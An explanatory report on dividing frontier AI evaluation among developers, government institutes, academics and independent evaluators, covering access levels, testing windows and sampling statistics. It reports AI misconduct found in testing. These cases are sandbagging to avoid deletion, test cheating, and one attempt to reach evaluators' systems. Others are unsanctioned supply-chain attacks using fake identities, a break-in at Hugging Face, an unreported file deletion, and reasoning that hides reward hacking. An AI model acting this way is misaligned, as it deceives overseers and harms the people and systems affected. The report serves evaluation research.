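# Who should evaluate frontier AI: dividing the work among developers, government institutes and academic researchers

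## What is being divided, and among whom?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes, university researchers and a small number of specialist organisations test the same models, sometimes before release but often only afterwards. People disagree about which of these groups should do which part of the work because the groups differ in how much of a model they can see, how much time and computing power they have, what they may publish and whom they depend on.

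In the late summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Under the company's rules for such decisions, its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did well again, and also used two flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. Experts also had it attack a hardened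 browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, judged its safeguards strong enough for release, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

### One test, two kinds of work

OpenAI needed ExploitBench to help decide, by the release date, whether the model crossed the threshold and, if so, whether it could be released with its safeguards. In decision-oriented testing like this, the answer has to be good enough to act on, and it loses most of its value after the release.

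Foundational evaluation research studies the tests themselves. Its questions include what a perfect score on ExploitBench implies about attacks on a live company network, whether a second round of runs would give the same score, and how many months a benchmark built from new flaws remains uncontaminated. OpenAI could replace the contaminated test without answering these questions in general, and it had little reason to try with a launch pending.

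The difference is easy to blur because developers also run tests that no decision depends on. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, separates the evaluations that inform its Critical cyber assessment from "additional informational assessments". Both sets of tests measure a model, so neither is research into the measurements themselves.

The central concept is validity, which *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. Validity therefore belongs to the claim someone draws from a test, and the same test can support a modest claim but not a more ambitious one. The paper's example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and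 chemistry, but poor evidence of general reasoning.

They distinguish five types of validity, which carry over to the cyber case without much strain:

- **Content validity:** does the test cover every relevant stage and kind of attack?
- **Criterion validity:** do its results agree with an established measure of hacking skill?
- **Construct validity:** does it measure that skill, or something else such as memory of published exploits?
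- **External validity:** do the results hold outside the test, on a network with people defending it?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the score?

Reliability is the narrower question of whether a test gives about the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A model that has memorised the answers will score 100% every time, so its scores are perfectly reliable but aren't a valid measure of skill.

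Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters, the flag, inside a target computer system. Scoring is simple, since the model either produces the flag or fails. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined how six models did it. On Cybench, a well-known set of these tasks, the models recovered the flag in 36% of runs, and only 62% of those recoveries came from genuine exploitation rather than a shortcut (both figures are medians). A release team could not have learned how many recoveries used shortcuts from the success rate alone.

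Shortcuts raise scores, but weak elicitation lowers them. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do, so a low score may reflect a weak model or too little effort by the testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied this with Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

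That regularity matters when a decision depends on a threshold. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings. Suppose a developer had set its danger line at 20%. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would record about 17% and clear the model, while testers who went on to 20 million would record about 23% and flag the same model. The effect may be particular to cyber tasks, since AISI notes that results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest it does not hold for all software engineering. It looks solid within cyber, though, because AISI also compared seven models on simulated networks and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

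Refusals can also hide capability. Developers train public models to decline harmful requests, so a refusal in a test reveals little about what the model could do for an attacker who got round that training. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a "no danger" finding about misuse may be justifiable if evaluators get more access than the public, such as models without safety training and permission to fine-tune them. They are much less hopeful about models that act on their own, partly because a model might underperform on purpose.

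That last worry connects to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, which may change how it behaves. If a test finds no failures, the model may be safe, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

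### Three steps in every evaluation

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries. It split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the Astra case, developing the method meant choosing the software flaws and writing the scoring rule. Collecting the evidence meant connecting the model, paying for the runs and reading the logs. Judging the evidence meant deciding whether the results amounted to "Critical".

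One organisation can hold all three steps, as OpenAI did with its rebuilt ExploitBench, but the steps can also be split. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AISI's own simulated corporate network, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra later completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Irregular and AISI could both interpret their results, but the decision to release stayed with OpenAI.

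Other industries divide the steps in different ways. In aviation, Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while the public body only checks the auditors. In nuclear cybersecurity, everyone helps develop the audit, public bodies and the operators themselves collect evidence, and public bodies alone judge it.

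Influence over an evaluation also depends on which steps a participant controls. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes ran them and scored the results with their own tools. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were best placed to catch the Kiswahili errors but had little control over the scoring tools. The records do not show that this division of labour caused the errors, or whether Kenya chose its role. They do show that choosing a scoring rule, which looks like part of designing a test, already settles much of how the results are judged.

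### Four kinds of actor

Independent evaluators, non-governmental bodies whose main work is assessing other organisations' models, do much of the outside testing before release. The usual contrast between developers on one side and governments and academics on the other leaves them out. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it access and tokens. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to this new class of professionals. Independent evaluators lack a government institute's public mandate but see models that most university researchers cannot, so counting them as either would distort the comparison.

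SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, provides an example of this work. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists access on October 26, preliminary findings on October 30, a final report on November 13 and public release on November 17. The evaluators received several variants of the model, including one without biological safeguards. They found that an early version with its external filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This was useful decision-oriented testing, and all of it took place in the pre-deployment window, the time an evaluator has with a model before release.

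Access determines how much a tester can learn in that window, and it comes in three broad levels. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester inspect and modify everything inside the model. A developer can also offer structured access, where testers use the model under controls, through an interface or at a secure site, while the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay with the company. Some independent evaluators are embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers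 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | Access | Compute | Time | Freedom to publish | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | White-box, from training onwards | Largest | Long, but with a launch date | Full control over its own results | Lowest: it judges its own product |
| **Government institute** | Early, by agreement; level varies | Substantial public budget | Short before release, open-ended after | Subject to agreements and security concerns | High from developers, lower from its own government |
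| **Academic researchers** | Mostly black-box on commercial models; white-box on open ones | Smallest | Years, usually after release | Highest | High, unless a developer supplies the resources |
| **Independent evaluator** | Early, by invitation; sometimes without safeguards | Modest, often with developers' credits | Days to weeks before release | Depends on terms with the developer | No product to sell, but reliant on goodwill |

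These entries are starting assumptions, and several already look doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites cases in which third parties reportedly used scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and structure, to reveal greater cyber capabilities than pre-deployment tests had measured, so a developer's superior access may not give it the most accurate picture of its own model. Academic independence has exceptions too. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, whose makers tested OpenAI's models partly on free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues also set a demanding standard for the last column, requiring an independent evaluator to be free to choose its methods and report its findings, able to run and repeat the tests, and likely to exist long enough to continue the work.

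Other evaluators may get less time than SecureBio, which had 18 days from access to final report. Some testers told Axios they had days instead of weeks, and some had to share a single connection with usage caps (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed such problems to the arrangement being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side."

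### The same people and the same money

Decision-oriented testing and foundational research draw on the same small pool of staff. Testing a model against expert attackers and finding out whether that test was any good both require people who know machine learning and the field in question, such as network intrusion. AISI once planned its work in tiers, and according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, quick automated checks take one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, while full expert testing can take several. A team facing a release date will probably run the test and put off studying how good it was.

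Cost has the same effect. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. Running a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost around $10,000 for one model, which is manageable, but a researcher who wants to compare six models at five budgets must pay for many times more runs. New test material can cost far more. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a single undisclosed software flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, buying twenty, the number of disclosed flaws in OpenAI's rebuilt benchmark, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

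Still, each kind of work depends on the other. A release team needs research on token budgets to know whether a low score is meaningful, and research on cheating to know whether to trust a high one. Researchers need real evaluations of current models because these reveal unexpected behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* came from the institute's own cyber tests. Every model that AISI checked for cheating had attempted it. In the most striking case, staff had accidentally misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Checking for such behaviour now slows AISI's results, and cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

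Researchers without early access encounter these problems late. Five of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied benchmarked model capabilities. None of the five documents access to a model before its release, so their evidence arrived after the developers had decided to release the model.

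## How much can an outsider learn with limited access and time?

Early access can range from three days of querying a nearly finished model to a month with its internals and the developer's own test reports. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They worry most about false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability. They expect more access to reduce false positives too, because evaluators who can repeat a surprising result are less likely to overstate it.

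### Model access, information and time

Black-box access can include more than queries to the released model. The developer can also let evaluators query checkpoints saved at different points in training, a helpful-only version, or a version with its classifiers (separate filters that screen prompts and answers) turned off. It can show them the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

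The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber classifiers off. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Other language models simulated its entire environment, so no real system was at risk. The classifiers are meant to block this kind of activity, so if AISI had left them on, it would have measured the filters along with the model.

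Grey-box access lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it picks each word, and see the classifiers' responses. It also gives them log-probabilities, which record how likely each possible next token was. A little fine-tuning can bring out ability that prompting missed, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. Log-probabilities save time. If a model would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs thousands of them to measure that rate, but can read it from a single query with log-probabilities. The saving shrinks for an agent that works for hours, because the result depends on a long series of actions and on how the test environment responds.

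White-box access lets evaluators see a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would change its output). Evaluators can train simple detectors, called probes, to read a concept such as "this is a test" from the activations. They can also alter the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. On openly available models, attacks on the internals have uncovered harmful behaviour that was not found by questioning the models from outside.

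Developers can also vary how much they disclose about the training data, the configuration of the deployed system, their own evaluations and their safety measures. For internal evaluations, the minimum is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI once gave METR when it stated that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The fullest disclosure would include complete reports and transcripts, which would let outsiders check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

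How useful this access is depends on how much time evaluators have. In three weeks or less, they mostly run existing tests and find the obvious problems, while a longer evaluation lets them build, debug and repeat new tests. Someone with four days will hardly get through a long set of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation by reducing the number of samples needed, but they don't think one kind of access can fully replace another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outside even with complete documentation.

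### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | What evaluators get | What they can do | Errors this reduces | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions and chain of thought; mostly minimal information; at least 20 business days | Prompt and attack the model without refusals or filters in the way | Misses caused by refusals and filters | Misuse of a model without safeguards |
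| **AL2** | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls, classifier responses; detailed test methods; at least 20 business days | Train the model to reveal hidden ability; aim attacks at weak points in safeguards | Misses caused by weak elicitation; errors from small samples | Leaks of ways round the safeguards; clues to the model's size and design |
| **AL3** | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives; full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Read and alter internal states; check the developer's own results | Misses caused by deliberate underperformance; misreading of the developer's tests | Reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly its weights |

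They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a deployment decision depends on the results. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra depended on test results, so by that rule it called for AL3.

Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet they set the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2. Their taxonomy also lists activations under grey-box access, but evaluators get them only at AL3. Reporting "grey-box access" therefore doesn't tell readers which level applied, and evaluators would do better to list what the developer provided.

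Developers limit access mainly because of the security risks. Records of successful attacks on safeguards would help criminals if they leaked, and evaluators who work for several developers might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by offering structured access, issuing accounts that expire, logging every action, or hosting evaluators in secure rooms. They therefore judge AL2 "clearly within reach". They base this on practice in other industries and a few precedents, and don't measure how often these protections fail.

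Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores so that they could refine their attacks as they went. (CAISI is the American government's testing centre, since renamed CAISSI.) Anthropic also kept in daily contact with them at critical points, which suggests that outside testing takes staff time, often just before a launch, because somebody inside the company has to set up the access and answer questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments, which might eventually let outsiders test a model without exposing the developer's secrets or their own questions.

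### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU

These levels have legal significance because of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers that sign the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues write that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and that the Code does not specify what each involves. They match the three phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

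For AL1, Charnock and colleagues start from what developers already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have given outsiders black-box access before release, so this looks like best practice. The Code also requires signatories to give external evaluators monitoring a released model access to the versions with the fewest safety measures and to those versions' chains of thought. Providing the same access before release should carry similar risks and costs, so Charnock and colleagues infer that AL1 should include it.

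AL2 consists largely of access that at least one developer has provided, such as fine-tuning, log-probabilities or control over sampling. AL3 goes further than any of these. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that white-box methods had proved useful on open models but that no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed model.

This is an interpretation by researchers, who acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The AL2 mapping seems the weakest part, since separate precedents don't show that any evaluator ever received everything AL2 includes. Another problem is that the standard is tied to current practice, so it would presumably fall if developers all became less generous.

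The Code is much more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for external evaluations, states that evaluating substantially new systems often requires the same amount of time.

### How long testers actually get

Few documented testing windows come close to that. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the durations given in public documents, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its findings. The table shows the more recent durations, along with SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

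| Model | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
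| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days to final report |

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on August 7. That period just meets the EU figure if METR kept its access until release, which is unclear. SecureBio's 18 days included 14 weekdays. For many models, developers don't publish how long evaluators had access, so the list may not represent the whole industry, but a developer that gave a long access period would have little reason to hide it.

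If the testing window is short, an evaluator may also reach no result. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator specialising in AI deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

Outside evaluators sometimes get no access to a model before its release. Anthropic gave AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1, 2026, although it gave access to comparable American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra around the same time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so its access depended on the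 developer.

### What five days of computing can rule out

An evaluator with only a week of access has time for fewer runs, and so is more likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as deleting the logs of its own activity, in 1 run out of 1,000. A million runs after release would contain about 1,000 cases. If the behaviour has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 500 runs that is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. For 3,000 runs it is about 5%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 4,600.

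By the same arithmetic, evaluators who see no incidents in n runs can rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Five hundred runs without an incident are therefore compatible with a true rate of 6 in 1,000, six times the rate in the example.

If each run takes two hours and the evaluators can keep 50 going at once, 3,000 runs take 60 rounds, or five days without a break. A three-day window, like AISI's with Claude Opus 4.6, fits 1,800 runs if the first round starts as soon as access opens, and the evaluators would still have about a 17% chance of missing the behaviour. If they spend one day setting up and one day reading results, only 600 runs fit and the chance of a miss rises to 55%.

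The five days also leave out most of the work. A more realistic plan might look like this:

- two days to connect the model and adapt the test to it
- one day of trial runs to compare prompts, tools and token limits
- five days for the main runs
- one day to repeat the fifth of them that a technical fault spoiled
- two days to read the suspicious transcripts.

That comes to 11 days for one behaviour, in one kind of scenario, on one version of the model. If the developer supplies a new checkpoint halfway through, clean runs on the old one are only weak evidence about the new one. The 5% figure assumes that whoever reads the transcripts spots every case. If an automated reader catches 80% of them, the chance of missing the behaviour in 3,000 runs rises to 9%.

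Technical faults are common enough to plan for. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated corporate network, a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute. With 50 running in parallel, 3,000 runs like it would cost $150,000 and take more than 13 days. At about $10 each, the average for AISI's long cyber attempts, 3,000 runs would cost $30,000. Neither total includes salaries.

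AISI needed far fewer than 3,000 runs, however. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate under those conditions was at least 78%. EconoTimes reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model, failed every test. An outsider with a few days can often show that a model has a capability. But before a release, a developer usually wants reassurance that the model does not have a rare and dangerous behavior, and showing that takes far more runs.

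### When the model recognises the test

More runs help only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways that a model's awareness of being tested can distort results. On a test of capability, the model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). On a test of propensity, or what the model tends to do, it may act more cooperatively than it would after release. In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score.

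O'Brien also cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Black-box evaluators who search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested would therefore find fewer in the newer model, even though it recognises tests more often.

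If the model in the sampling example recognised 80% of tests and held back its dangerous behaviour in those, the rate under test would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The chance of missing the behaviour in 3,000 runs would then rise from 5% to 55%. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the behaviour.

Real models may hold back less completely than that. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. This is good evidence that awareness of being evaluated changes behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning and measured the effect. If awareness lowered the rate of a behaviour by the same proportion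 as in the removal test, the chance of missing that behaviour in 3,000 runs would rise from 5% to about 19%.

This result supports letting outsiders edit a model's written reasoning, which takes more than ordinary access but doesn't require activations or gradients. Apollo uses it to argue for white-box access, but Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence for that. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that translates activations into words found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to being tested, in both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. An outsider who saw only the chain of thought would have missed most of this.

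Still, nobody can check a probe's results against a known record of what the model represents internally. Researchers build these probes from contrasting sets of prompts, and a probe may pick up a difference between the sets other than the intended one. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. The evidence justifies outside trials of white-box methods, but it doesn't yet show how much more reliable they would make release decisions.

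The benefit of white-box access also depends on the claim being tested. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill, whether or not it knew it was in a test. White-box access is most valuable when the result is reassuring, for example when a model showed no sign of deception. For such cases, Apollo Research proposes a workable rule that external evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo later went further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing for embedded evaluators because some of the worst risks arise inside the company before there is a final model to test.

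### Why access isn't enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that key companies have committed to letting outside evaluators in, but someone still has to make sure that the results are useful. Access lets evaluators collect more observations, which become evidence when they bear on a definite claim and the test would probably have come out differently if the claim were false.

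Both conditions are hard to meet for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Even an auditor with complete access would have little definite to audit, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could check, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it.

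The sampling example shows what a checkable claim might look like. If a developer stated that its model deletes logs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks of a described kind, outsiders could test that with a few thousand runs. Even with full access, they couldn't test a statement that the model is "well aligned" that way.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading AI evaluations as biologists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI measured success on a simulated network with the model's safeguards off, no security team watching and an accidental head start. Thesis9 notes that this shows a big jump in ability but doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. Deeper access to the model wouldn't close that gap, and a more realistic network with people defending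 it would help more.

Evaluators searching for weaknesses often need access before anyone knows which claims to test. Government testers who explored Anthropic's safeguards over a long period could find complex flaws that nobody had predicted, and a working attack is convincing without any prior claim. But the value of a search that finds nothing, like that of 500 clean runs, depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if one existed.

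### What outsiders can do with less

Outsiders can answer some questions without special access to the model. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the resulting index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

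The review also showed that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had noticed that the two models scored about the same, which was true of an early checkpoint. Other benchmarks had hidden the gap because both models were close to the maximum score. Epoch AI could work this out from published results, but only because AISI and others with access had tested the April version.

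Public evidence was less helpful on whether Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding new flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and that much spending might have produced a spike with an older model too. In the code of curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. To separate the model's ability from the effect of the spending, someone would have to test old and new models on the same code with the same budget, which requires access to Mythos Preview.

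Gray Swan, a security company, collects new data instead. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and test each new release. The tracker's front page doesn't specify what access they had to each model. Ordinary commercial access would be enough for the tracker's best-known result, the share of runs in which an agent cheats on a task, because measuring it requires only setting the task and recording what the agent does.

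*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so each model gets at least 125 runs, which is plenty to separate 0.8% from 62.8%. But 125 runs would have an 88% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs, and the rates alone don't show whether the best models cheat less in general or only when they recognise a test.

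Black-box testing is often the right way to test safeguards, because most attackers have no more access than that. Gray Swan's public competitions have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024, far more than any evaluator could collect in the time available before deployment. In the November 2026 round, participants got past the safeguards of GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and those of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. Customers can use such figures to choose between models, but results for models already on sale come too late to inform the developer's decision to release them.

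## What can developers test that others cannot?

Frontier developers can test a model from the early stages of training until long after its release, and they hold records that nobody else sees. They also profit from good results and choose which ones to publish.

### From training to release

Developers save checkpoints throughout training. Their staff can run the same test on each one to see when a behaviour appeared and which change in the training came just before it. They can also repeat part of the training with one setting changed, which is the surest way to find a cause. An outsider with two late checkpoints can compare them but can't rerun any of the training.

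The developer also trains the helpful-only version of the model, so its staff can measure capability without asking anyone for access. They can search the training data for a benchmark's questions, while outsiders have to guess from suspiciously good answers whether the model has seen them. A search can still miss leaked answers, because an article about a software flaw can give away the answer to a test question without containing the question itself.

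Companies usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, but their own staff can read all of it. OpenAI monitors everything the model Astra does inside the company, including its full chain of thought, and runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

After release, the developer also has records of how people use the model. Staff can give a new model real requests that users sent to an old one, and the new model is less likely to recognise these as a test than it would an invented scenario. Staff can also check whether a safeguard would have stopped a past failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

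Developers can also run thousands of tests more easily than outsiders because they own or rent the computers and don't pay the prices customers do, although they need the same machines for training.

The last advantage is that developers can act on a result, even an uncertain one. On August 7, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back for longer certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and restarted the main one on August 28. An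 outside evaluator with the same evidence could only have recommended these steps.

A developer can still choose the wrong test. For one evaluation, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets in the systems around those tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

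Both results can be right. OpenAI had focused its alignment training on respect for security restrictions, and it modelled its test on an incident it wanted to prevent from recurring. AISI's simulations instead gave the model an opportunity to attack software suppliers. A developer that trains against a known failure and then tests for it learns whether the training worked, but learns much less about what the model will do in other situations.

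### Google's accidental experiment on written reasoning

Some evaluation research requires access to training. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

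According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of terms related to hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

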